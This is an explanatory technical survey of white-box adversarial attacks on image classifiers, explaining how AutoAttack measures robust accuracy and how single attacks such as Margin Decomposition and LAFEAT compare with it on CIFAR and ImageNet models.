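# Single attacks reported to outperform the AutoAttack ensemble

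## How AutoAttack estimates robust accuracy and what it means to beat it

AutoAttack is a set of four attacks used to measure how well an image classifier withstands small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it as a minimum test for new defences, and it soon became the standard one. A model's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that it still classifies correctly after the attacks, so a stronger attack produces a lower figure. Several research groups have since published single attacks that leave fewer images correctly classified than AutoAttack's four attacks do together, usually with less computation.

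### The threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed specifically to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. A typical case is a photograph of a dog that the model labels as a cat after changes too small for a person to notice. Any such definition needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Here the attacker wants any wrong label.

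The attacker also knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it. Researchers call this the white-box setting. It follows the cryptographic principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

The L-infinity norm limits the attacker by capping the change to each pixel value separately, so all pixels may change at once. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the usual cap is 8/255, so each colour value of a pixel may move up or down by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the cap is 4/255. These caps are small enough that the correct label should stay the same. Carlini and colleagues concede that the L-infinity limit is a poor match for real-world threats, but they think a model that fails under it will almost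 certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A model is robust on an image if it gives the right label to every permitted version of that image. Its true robust accuracy is the share of test images on which it is robust. Nobody can compute that share for a large network, because there are too many permitted versions to check. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020). Evaluators therefore search for a misclassified version of each image and count the images for which they find none.

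### Projected gradient descent and its losses

Most of these searches are based on projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard attack. The paper also used PGD for defence, through adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images with PGD and trains the model on the results. Most models that withstand attack today come from some variant of that method.

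PGD starts from the original image or a random point near it, and repeats one update:

x ← clip( x + η · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

Here x is the current image, y its true class, L a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and η the step size. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel value moves by the same amount η. Clipping then moves any value that is more than 8/255 (or 4/255) from the original, or outside the valid pixel range, back to the nearest allowed value. Each update requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

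Much depends on the choice of L. Write z(i) for the logit of class i, the raw score that the classifier gives the class before it turns scores into probabilities. Three losses recur in this literature:

- Cross-entropy loss: −z(y) + log Σ exp z(j), summed over all classes j. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true class.
- Margin loss: max z(i) − z(y), where the maximum runs over the wrong classes. It is positive exactly when some wrong class outscores the true one, that is, when the attack has succeeded.
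- Difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss: the margin loss divided by z₁ − z₃, the distance between the highest and the third-highest logit.

Croce and Hein added the DLR loss because scaling up a model's logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish without changing the model's decision on any image. For example, if three classes have logits 5, 3 and 1 and the first is the true class, the cross-entropy loss is 0.14, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 brings the probability of the true class so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds the other two probabilities to zero. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient then become zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The margin loss becomes −200, while the DLR loss is still −0.5.

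Croce and Hein encountered this problem in a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Nearly every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was largely ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. This is an example of gradient masking, where a property of the defence makes gradients uninformative, so gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist. The margin loss is less fragile than cross-entropy, but it also depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein compared it with the DLR loss on 43 models. The margin loss did up to 21 points worse on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

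### Restarts and starting points

A run of PGD can stall at a point where no small step raises the loss, even when an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the permitted region. The usual remedy is to restart the attack on the same image from a different point. Random starting points work poorly, however, because a deep network gives nearly the same logits at most of them.

Output diversified initialization (ODI) spreads out an attack's starting points. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, draw one random number between −1 and 1 for each class and treat the list as a direction w in logit space. They take two gradient steps to push the model's logits as far as possible along w, using the same sign-and-clip update as PGD, and start the attack from the resulting point. Each restart gets a new w. On a robust CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits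 of two starting points was 6.41 with ODI and 0.38 with uniform random starts.

ODI also made the attack stronger. Tashiro and colleagues gave PGD the same budget with and without ODI, 20 restarts of 20 steps each, and counted the two ODI steps toward it. Plain PGD left 46.06% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, and PGD with ODI left 44.45%. On ImageNet the figure fell from 43.5% to 42.3%, but on MNIST's handwritten digits it fell only from 90.31% to 90.21%. A tuned version of the ODI attack with 3,000 steps per image reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 model. The best earlier result was 44.03%, which took 180,000 steps and came from MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at a different wrong class in each restart. Many of the attacks that later challenged AutoAttack use ODI or a modified form of it.

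### The four components

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that a user has nothing to tune.

APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. Ordinary PGD keeps the step size constant, and the best value differs from model to model. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of twice the permitted change and adds some momentum from the previous step. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. It then resumes from the best point so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack therefore takes large steps for long stretches early on and searches more locally later. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of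 PGD on 32 of the 43 models. AutoAttack runs APGD-CE once, for 100 steps.

APGD-T uses the same step-size rule with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which increases as the logit of one chosen wrong class rises relative to that of the true class. It runs 100 steps against each of nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. Croce and Hein preferred it to the untargeted version because it gave lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, sometimes by more than ten points. It is the strongest component of AutoAttack on most models outside MNIST.

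FAB-T, the targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, rather than raising a loss within the limit. AutoAttack counts a success if that change fits within the limit. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) use the gradients at the current point to approximate the boundary between the true class and another class by a flat surface. They project the current point and the original image onto that surface, then move to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly. Once the label changes, the attack steps a tenth of the way back towards the original and repeats the process to find a smaller change. It needs no chosen step size, and multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect it. In AutoAttack it also runs against nine target classes. The untargeted version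 needs gradients for every class at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so gradient masking does not affect it. It starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, each at the edge of the permitted range. At every step it picks a random square of the image, shifts its colours to the upper or lower edge of that range, and keeps the change only if the true class's score falls relative to the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image.

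The mixture is deliberate, as the results on four CIFAR-10 models show. The first model, by Madry and colleagues, is a common reference point. The second is by Wang and Zhang (2019), and the third is the model by Atzmon and colleagues with the vanishing gradients. The fourth, by Xiao and colleagues (2020), has jumps in its output that disrupt gradient methods. All figures are robust accuracies in percent from Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper.

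| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The Atzmon model would have looked almost unbreakable if tested with APGD-CE alone. FAB-T failed on every image against the Xiao model, where Square Attack was by far the best component. For all but one of the paper's 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own publication had reported, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten points.

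### How the ensemble counts

In each row of the table, AutoAttack's robust accuracy is lower than that of its best component because AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this attack bundling and recommended it over the older practice of reporting the best attack's result. An example with five images and two attacks shows the difference.

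| Image | Attack A | Attack B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | succeeds |
| 3 | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| 4 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 5 | fails | fails | fails |
| Robust accuracy | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Attack B is weaker than A, but adding it halves the robust accuracy measured with A alone, because B succeeds on image 4, where A fails. An ensemble is useful because its attacks succeed on different images. In Goodfellow's extreme case, there are n attacks and n images, and each attack succeeds on a different image. Each attack alone then produces an error rate of 1/n, while all of them together produce an error rate of 100%.

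A single attack that beats AutoAttack must therefore break more images than AutoAttack's four attacks break together. Suppose that a third attack, C, succeeds on images 1, 3, 4 and 5 and fails on image 2. Its robust accuracy is 20%, the same as the ensemble's, but the two fail on different images, so running all three attacks would give 0%. Similarly, in a real comparison, if a single attack breaks 30 more images than AutoAttack in total, it must have broken at least 30 that AutoAttack missed, but it may also have missed some that AutoAttack broke.

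AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The resulting robust accuracy is the same as if all four had run on every image. An image that the model misclassifies under APGD-CE, the first attack, takes little computing time because the later attacks skip it. Most of the time goes to images that the model still classifies correctly after all four attacks.

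### RobustBench and the size of a point

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, is the main source of AutoAttack results. It ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also offer many of the models for download, and attack papers test mostly on these. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 186 robust models there. Under the L-infinity limits given above, 98 are for CIFAR-10, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet. The other 20 are CIFAR-10 models under a different distance measure. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the L-infinity limit has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

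RobustBench admits only models that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and do not run an optimization while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences breaking these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test is reliable on them. The software also prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks, since this is a sign of gradient masking.

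Strong attacks often differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, which corresponds to a small number of images. Each CIFAR test set has 10,000 images, so one image equals 0.01 point. For ImageNet, the maintainers drew 5,000 validation images at random and fixed the list, according to the appendices to *RobustBench*, so one image equals 0.02 point. If a challenger's robust accuracy is 0.1 point lower than AutoAttack's, it fools the model on ten more images on CIFAR or five more on ImageNet. On the Madry model in the table above, AutoAttack succeeds on 24 more images out of 10,000 than APGD-T alone.

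### Why the lower figure is closer to the truth

An attack that succeeds on an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, because anyone can check that the altered image stays within the limit and that the model mislabels it. When an attack fails, the evaluator cannot tell whether no adversarial example exists or the search missed one.

Every attack therefore fails on all the images where the model is truly robust, plus any others it misses, so the robust accuracy it measures is never below the true value. If attack A gives 53.1% and attack B gives 53.0% on the same model and test images, the true robust accuracy is at most 53.0%, and B's estimate is 0.1 percentage points closer to it. This requires only that both attacks are valid, meaning that their altered images stay within the limit and the model always gives the same answer to the same image. RobustBench excludes randomized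 models partly because their answers can vary.

Croce and colleagues call the accuracy measured under an attack an upper bound on robust accuracy. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, describe evaluation as a search for the "lower bound of robustness", meaning the lowest accuracy that any attack could reach. The two descriptions are compatible because stronger attacks lower the upper bound towards this value, which is the true robust accuracy.

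Attacks cannot establish how far the true robust accuracy lies below the best attack's figure. A lower bound requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the label. For one MNIST model by Zhang and colleagues (2020), such a proof covers 93.32% of the test images, while the model still classifies 93.96% correctly under AutoAttack. The true figure must lie between the two, so AutoAttack can have missed at most 64 of the 10,000 images. Bounds this tight are rare. For models not trained with certification in mind, the certified figure is often far below the true robust accuracy.

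### What counts as a single attack

The line between one attack and an ensemble is partly a matter of convention. Goodfellow points out that n random restarts of a gradient attack can be seen as n attacks. On that view almost every serious attack would be an ensemble, including APGD-T with its nine targets. Papers that claim to beat AutoAttack with a single attack use the term more loosely, to mean one search method that runs in the same way on every image, possibly many times. The runs may differ in starting point, target class or the loss prescribed by a fixed schedule. AutoAttack is an ensemble in a stronger sense because it combines different methods, namely gradient ascent, boundary projection and random search, and one may succeed on an image where another fails.

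Under this definition, single attacks have beaten AutoAttack from the beginning. Among Croce and Hein's 49 models, this happened on only one, a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues (2019), who had tested it themselves with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 steps. They reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The difference is three images, and the PGD attack used far more computation than AutoAttack. The gap is much larger on the model of Xiao and colleagues. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, on that model with 30 restarts instead of the standard one. Robust accuracy fell from the full ensemble's 18.50% to 7.40%, a difference of over a thousand images.

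## The Margin Decomposition attack

Margin Decomposition (MD) is a version of PGD that starts each run with only one half of the margin loss and later switches to the whole loss. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, designed it for models on which the two halves pull an attack in opposite directions. They tested it on 17 CIFAR-10 defences, where it outperformed every other untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label) they tried. It did not outperform AutoAttack on any of the 17, but a targeted form of MD outperformed AutoAttack on seven, by at most six images in 10,000.

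### Imbalanced gradients

The margin loss is z_max − z_y, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. An attack can increase it by raising z_max or lowering z_y, and the gradient of the loss is the sum of the gradients of z_max and −z_y. Ma and colleagues call these gradients imbalanced when one is so much larger than the other that it alone determines the attack's direction, and that direction is a poor one.

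The paper's example is a classifier that takes a single number x, has two logits, z₁ and z₂, and predicts class 1 whenever z₁ is at least as high as z₂. The original input is x = 0, its true class is 1, and the attacker may move it anywhere between −2 and +2. At x = 0, −z₁ rises to the right and z₂ rises to the left, but −z₁ is much steeper. If their slopes were +3 and −1, for example, the margin loss z₂ − z₁ would have a slope of +2, so PGD would step to the right. It would continue to +2, where z₁ is still higher and the attack fails. At −2, z₂ is higher, so the attack would have succeeded there. An attack that ignored z₁ and only raised z₂ would have moved left, toward −2.

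Cross-entropy can cause a related failure, because it depends only on the probability of the true class. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within the limit of 8/255. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class 20.24%, so the model still classifies the image correctly. In the second, the true class has 34.74% and the strongest wrong class 57.45%, so the model misclassifies it. But the first version has the higher cross-entropy loss (1.196 against 1.057), so an attack that keeps the version with the higher loss would discard the adversarial example.

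To measure imbalance in a real network, Ma and colleagues define the gradient imbalance ratio (GIR). For each pixel value of an image, they compare the gradient of z_max with the gradient of −z_y, and keep only the pixel values where the two have opposite signs. They divide these into two groups according to which term has the larger gradient. Let r₁ be the sum of |∇(z_max − z_y)| over the pixel values where z_max dominates, and r₂ the same sum where −z_y dominates. Then

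GIR = max( r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁ )

A ratio of 1 means neither term dominates overall. Suppose an image has four pixel values. The gradients of z_max and −z_y are +1 and −4 at the first, −1 and +4 at the second, +2 and −1 at the third, and +1 and +2 at the fourth. The fourth does not count because the signs agree. At the first two, −z_y dominates and the combined gradients are −3 and +3, so r₂ = 6. At the third, z_max dominates and the combined gradient is +1, so r₁ = 1. The GIR is therefore 6.

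Ma and colleagues averaged the GIR over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each model. Some defended models had a much higher GIR than either an undefended network or one with standard adversarial training. The paper focuses on four models: Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Sense, each named after the variant of adversarial training it uses. A high GIR is a warning sign, but it does not predict how far an ordinary attack will overestimate robustness. For example, a defence called MART has a higher GIR than Sense, but its robust accuracy under MD is also higher, at 51.50% against 39.91%. One reason is that GIR describes only the unaltered image, and the balance can change as soon as the attack starts altering it.

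Attacking with each term separately gave more direct evidence. On the model with standard adversarial training, 20 steps of PGD on either half of the margin loss broke fewer images than PGD on the whole loss, as expected when an attack ignores half the loss. On the four imbalanced models, PGD that only raised z_max broke more images than PGD on the whole loss. PGD with cross-entropy performed much like an attack that only lowers z_y, so the true-class term seems to dominate there too. Ma and colleagues also plotted the margin loss around an image for the Adv-Interp model. It was flat in the direction that lowers the true-class logit and rose steeply in the opposite direction, much as in the one-dimensional example.

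The usual checks for gradient masking do not detect this problem. Masked gradients typically make a single large step work better than many small ones, or make gradient-free attacks work better than gradient-based ones. Ma and colleagues found neither sign on the four models. PGD also broke every image once they removed the limit on how much it could change an image, so its gradients were usable. They then tried 100,000 random points around each of 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, and found no adversarial examples.

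Restarting PGD from random points barely helped either. In *Imbalanced gradients*, the journal version of the study, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ran 100 restarts of 400 steps on 1,000 images. The Adv-Interp model still classified 71.64% of them correctly, compared with 45.07% of the full test set under MD.

### The two-stage attack

MD uses the same sign-and-clip update as PGD but changes the loss during the run. At step k of restart r, the loss is

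- z_max, if k < K′ and r is even
- −z_y, if k < K′ and r is odd
- z_max − z_y, if k ≥ K′

Each run starts from a random point within the limit and takes K = 100 steps. The first stage uses one term of the margin loss to move the image to a place where the two gradients are better balanced. At K′ = 20, the attack switches to the full margin loss, which is its actual objective. It isn't clear in advance which term is misleading, so the attack switches the first-stage term at each restart.

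The step size follows half a cosine wave in each stage. With ε for the largest permitted change, it is

- ε · (1 + cos(π(k − 1)/K′)) in the first stage
- ε · (1 + cos(π(k − K′)/(K − K′))) in the second stage

Both stages therefore start with a step of 2ε (16/255 on CIFAR-10), which can move a pixel value from one edge of the permitted range to the other. The step shrinks to ε halfway through the stage and almost to zero by the end. The large early steps help the attack leave flat regions such as the one around the Adv-Interp image. In tests on the imbalanced models, larger initial steps made the attack stronger, and the best length for the first stage was about 20 steps.

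Ma and colleagues describe MD's first stage as a way of choosing a starting point, so it is comparable to ODI. ODI picks its direction at random, whereas MD takes about 20 steps along one of the loss's two terms. On the Adv-Interp model, the imbalance ratio fluctuated widely after ODI's two steps but stayed low under MD.

An earlier version of the attack, described in *Imbalanced Gradients* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a workshop paper on 12 defences, switched losses halfway through a run of 40 steps. Each run began with one large step against the term that the first stage would leave out. On the Adv-Interp model, this start raised the attack's success rate to 54.67%, compared with 46.32% for a random start. The later versions went back to random starts and added the cosine schedule, but robust accuracy on that model hardly changed, going from 45.33% to 45.07%.

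Most of MD's success on this model comes from the first stage. The complete attack fooled the model on 45.18% of the test images, compared with 44.53% without the second stage and 43.17% with the two stages in reverse order.

The SDM attack of Liu and colleagues is similar but works with probabilities instead of logits. It first lowers the probability of the true class, then widens the gap between it and the highest wrong-class probability. On a model like Adv-Interp, its first stage would follow the true-class term, which misleads PGD, while MD leaves that term out on every second restart.

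### Label smoothing

Three of the four most imbalanced models, Adv-Interp, FeaScatter and Bilateral, use label smoothing. In ordinary training, the target for a photograph of a dog is a probability of 100% for "dog". Label smoothing spreads part of that probability equally across the other classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the wrong-class logits and shrinks their gradients, so the true-class term dominates. On these three models, robust accuracy was 22 to 28 points lower under MD than under PGD.

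To test the explanation, they trained the same network with and without label smoothing (strength 0.5), using both ordinary and adversarial training. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Training | PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 45.32 | 44.70 |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15 | 44.54 |

Under MD, label smoothing gives an undefended network no robustness and makes an adversarially trained one 0.16 points less robust. When tested only with PGD, the undefended network appears to gain some robustness and the adversarially trained one almost six points.

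Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment in the journal version and reported a smaller effect. With ordinary training, the smoothed network classified 7.87% of images correctly under PGD and 0.06% under MD. With adversarial training, smoothing raised accuracy by 1.4 points under PGD and 0.3 under MD. They attribute this milder effect to the attacked training images, which push the model towards particular wrong classes and so work against flat logits.

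This experiment provides limited evidence about AutoAttack. Untargeted APGD with the DLR loss, a close relative of AutoAttack's strongest component, reduced accuracy to 0.14% on the label-smoothed network with ordinary training. Label smoothing therefore weakened PGD with cross-entropy far more than it weakened the kind of attack that AutoAttack relies on.

Ma and colleagues also ran MD with the full margin loss in both stages, removing only the decomposition. On the adversarially trained network, this version left accuracy at 48.47% without smoothing and 48.37% with it, while complete MD left it at 46.31% and 46.60%. Splitting the loss therefore lowered accuracy by about two points in both cases, and slightly more without smoothing. Some of MD's advantage probably comes from searching along more varied paths for each image, which can help even when the gradients are balanced.

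Three other defences, MMA, Sense and JARN-AT1, also lost more than two points under MD relative to the best competing attack. Ma and colleagues offer explanations for these as well. MMA, for instance, trains on images near the boundary between classes and pushes the nearest boundary away, which tends to leave all wrong classes equally distant, much as label smoothing does. Ma and colleagues did not train matching networks with and without these techniques, so the evidence for these explanations is weaker than for label smoothing.

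### MD compared with other attacks and with AutoAttack

The main test covered 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under the usual limit of 8/255. Ma and colleagues compared MD with four other untargeted attacks, all with 100 steps per run: PGD with cross-entropy, PGD with the margin loss, PGD with ODI, and APGD with the DLR loss. MD gave the lowest robust accuracy on every model. Its lead over the best of the four ranged from 0.54 percentage points on AWP, one of the most robust models, to 6.41 on Sense. The lead was also large on Adv-Interp (5.78) and Bilateral (5.34).

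These leads depend on which attacks MD is compared with. The journal version added untargeted FAB, which starts by searching outside the permitted range and so avoids some of the imbalance. MD's lead then shrank to between 0.2 and a little over 4 points, except on Adv-Interp, where FAB was stronger and left 43.96% accuracy compared with MD's 45.07%.

AutoAttack was stronger than MD on all 17 models. The difference was smallest on AWP, where robust accuracy was 60.19% under MD and 60.05% under AutoAttack. It was largest on Adv-Interp, one of the models MD was designed to attack, where robust accuracy was 45.07% under MD and 36.46% under AutoAttack.

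The ranking is the same on newer models, but the differences are smaller. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 leading RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. All 29 had higher robust accuracy under MD than under AutoAttack, by 0.04 to 0.68 points. The paper ran MD only once per image, for 100 steps, so the attack's first stage could try only one of the two margin terms.

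The journal version does report two cases where MD alone beat AutoAttack, both on ImageNet. On XCiT-S, a vision transformer, Ma and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 40.26% under MD, while RobustBench lists 41.78% under AutoAttack. They report a similar result for FastAT, a model from a faster form of adversarial training. They took AutoAttack's figures from the leaderboard instead of running the ensemble themselves. Using different test images from RobustBench's could easily change a model's accuracy by a percentage point, so the two results would count as evidence against AutoAttack only if both attacks had used the same images.

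### MD-MT and MDE

Ma and colleagues also built a multi-targeted version, MD-MT, which replaces z_max with the logit z_t of one chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, it attacks each of the nine wrong classes in turn, for 100 steps each, and keeps the strongest result. This is only enough steps for one run per target, so each target gets only one of the two possible first stages.

Targeting every class made the attack much stronger on the imbalanced models. On Adv-Interp, robust accuracy fell from 45.07% under MD to 37.54% under MD-MT. Targeting alone was not enough, since robust accuracy on the same model was still 66.30% under the older MultiTargeted attack.

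MDE, the ensemble version, is AutoAttack with MD-MT in place of APGD-T and MD in place of Square Attack. It keeps APGD-CE and FAB. Because MDE is an ensemble, its results do not show that a single attack can outperform AutoAttack.

Ma and colleagues compare MD-MT with other multi-targeted attacks and MDE with AutoAttack, but not MD-MT with AutoAttack. Both MD-MT and AutoAttack ran on the same 17 models, so their results can be compared. The table below names each model by its defence. The gap is AutoAttack's robust accuracy minus the other attack's, in percentage points, so a positive gap means that AutoAttack was weaker.

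| Defence | AutoAttack | MD-MT | Gap | MDE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 41.51 | 41.45 | +0.06 | 41.34 | +0.17 |
| AT-HE | 51.09 | 51.04 | +0.05 | 51.06 | +0.03 |
| AT-PT | 54.91 | 54.87 | +0.04 | 54.86 | +0.05 |
| AT-ES | 52.34 | 52.31 | +0.03 | 52.30 | +0.04 |
| MART | 50.94 | 50.91 | +0.03 | 50.89 | +0.05 |
| TRADES | 52.54 | 52.51 | +0.03 | 52.51 | +0.03 |
| RST | 59.56 | 59.55 | +0.01 | 59.53 | +0.03 |
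| Dynamic | 42.90 | 42.91 | −0.01 | 42.89 | +0.01 |
| AWP | 60.05 | 60.07 | −0.02 | 60.00 | +0.05 |
| R-WRN | 62.54 | 62.57 | −0.03 | 62.54 | 0.00 |
| SAT | 44.45 | 44.49 | −0.04 | 44.45 | 0.00 |
| FeaScatter | 36.65 | 36.72 | −0.07 | 36.25 | +0.40 |
| UAT | 56.11 | 56.19 | −0.08 | 56.16 | −0.05 |
| JARN-AT1 | 16.55 | 16.63 | −0.08 | 16.51 | +0.04 |
| Bilateral | 36.61 | 37.03 | −0.42 | 36.48 | +0.13 |
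| Sense | 34.19 | 34.87 | −0.68 | 33.84 | +0.35 |
| Adv-Interp | 36.46 | 37.54 | −1.08 | 36.55 | −0.09 |

MD-MT outperformed AutoAttack on 7 of the 17 models, by one to six images out of 10,000. AutoAttack was stronger on the other ten, by up to 108 images. APGD-T alone comes within a few images of MD-MT on most of these models, so the decomposed loss adds little once an attack tries every target. AutoAttack's largest leads over MD-MT are on Adv-Interp, Sense and Bilateral, which are all strongly imbalanced. AutoAttack includes FAB, which handles imbalance in its own way, and this may explain part of those leads. The journal version adds three models with other network designs, and MD-MT outperformed AutoAttack on one of them, by one image.

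The seven small wins are also uncertain. On AT-HE, MDE left 51.06% accuracy, while MD-MT, one of its members, left 51.04% when run alone. An ensemble can't do worse than one of its members in the same run, so these figures must come from separate runs that differed by at least two images. Four of MD-MT's seven wins are by three images or fewer.

MDE was stronger than AutoAttack on 13 models, equal on two and weaker on two. One of the two losses was on Adv-Interp, although the published table lists the difference as −0.09, which in that table means a win for MDE. The accuracies beside it show that AutoAttack was stronger (36.46%, against 36.55% for MDE). The journal version keeps this row and states that MDE wins on 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 models, but its columns show 15.

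MDE's largest gains, on FeaScatter and Sense, are more informative than its number of wins. On FeaScatter, it found adversarial examples for at least 40 images that AutoAttack had missed. Both ensembles contain APGD-CE and FAB, so most of these extra successes probably came from MD and MD-MT. However, MDE lacks Square Attack and so has no member that works without gradients. It would probably do much worse than AutoAttack on some models, such as that of Xiao and colleagues.

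## LAFEAT, an attack through a network's intermediate layers

LAFEAT is a version of PGD that attacks one of a network's intermediate layers together with its final output. *LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) compares the attack with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR models and reports a lower robust accuracy under LAFEAT on all of them. On 16 of the models the difference was only 6 to 17 images out of 10,000, but on one it was 226. Unlike AutoAttack, LAFEAT requires the evaluator to train extra classifiers for every model.

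### Errors that start inside the network

A deep network passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer turns the previous layer's output into a set of numbers called latent features, and the last layer produces the logits. PGD, MD and AutoAttack's gradient attacks compute their losses from the logits alone.

Yu and colleagues attacked the latent features instead. They attached a small classifier to an intermediate layer, trained it to predict the image's class from that layer's features, and ran PGD on this classifier's loss. In a first test, on a network without adversarial training, they attacked the 17th convolutional layer for ten steps. The changes to the features grew from layer to layer and made the network's prediction wrong, even though the attack did not use the final logits.

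Yu and colleagues then ran 100 steps of the same attack on seven published CIFAR-10 defences: Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Sense, neural level sets (Atzmon and colleagues' model with the vanishing gradients), manifold regularization, stylized adversarial defence and prototype conformity loss. Ordinary PGD with 100 steps had left six with a robust accuracy between about 60% and 80%, and the seventh with 19.42%. Attacking an early layer often fooled the whole network far more effectively. They suggest that a defence can make the final loss nearly flat around an image, leaving PGD little gradient to follow, while the latent features still change quickly.

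Kumari, Singh and colleagues had already found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) that adversarial training protects a network's input much better than its intermediate layers. Their attack on those layers performed about as well as PGD.

The results on the seven defences show that PGD had overestimated their robustness, but AutoAttack had already lowered the estimates for all seven to 40.22% or less. To outperform AutoAttack, Yu and colleagues combined their use of the intermediate layer with several techniques from earlier attacks.

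### How the attack works

LAFEAT first trains the extra classifiers, or heads. Each head averages every feature channel of its layer over all positions in the image, then computes one logit per class as a weighted sum of these averages. For ten classes, a head on a layer with 640 channels has only 6,410 trainable parameters. Yu and colleagues train the heads with cross-entropy on the model's training images and keep the network frozen, so the model under test does not change.

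The attack uses one head at a time. To choose it, the evaluator attacks the test images with each head in turn, weighting the head and the final output equally, and keeps the most effective one. On most models this was the head on the second-to-last residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it), so the evaluator can usually skip the search. The model with prototype conformity loss was an exception, since its most effective head was on the sixth block from the end.

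At each step, the attack computes the final logits z_out and the head's logits z_head. It also computes the margin σ by which the true class leads the highest wrong class in each set. It then combines the two sets and applies cross-entropy to the result:

- z = β · z_out/σ_out + (1 − β) · z_head/σ_head
- L = −z(y) + log Σ exp z(j), summed over all classes j

The weight β lies between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 the attack ignores the head. (This follows the paper's pseudocode. Elsewhere in the paper, β is the weight of the head.)

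Dividing by σ solves the scaling problem that led Croce and Hein to the DLR loss. Logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, have a margin of 2, so dividing by σ gives 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, for a loss of 0.41. If a defence multiplies its logits by 100, the margin becomes 200 and the loss is still 0.41. The attack must treat σ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the scaled margin would always equal 1, and the loss would not reward reducing the true class's lead.

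The division also puts the two sets of logits on the same scale. Suppose the head gives the same image logits of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. Its margin is 0.4, so dividing by it gives 2, 0.5 and 1. With β = 0.5, the combined logits are 2.25, 1 and 0.75. Without the division, the larger final logits would dominate the sum.

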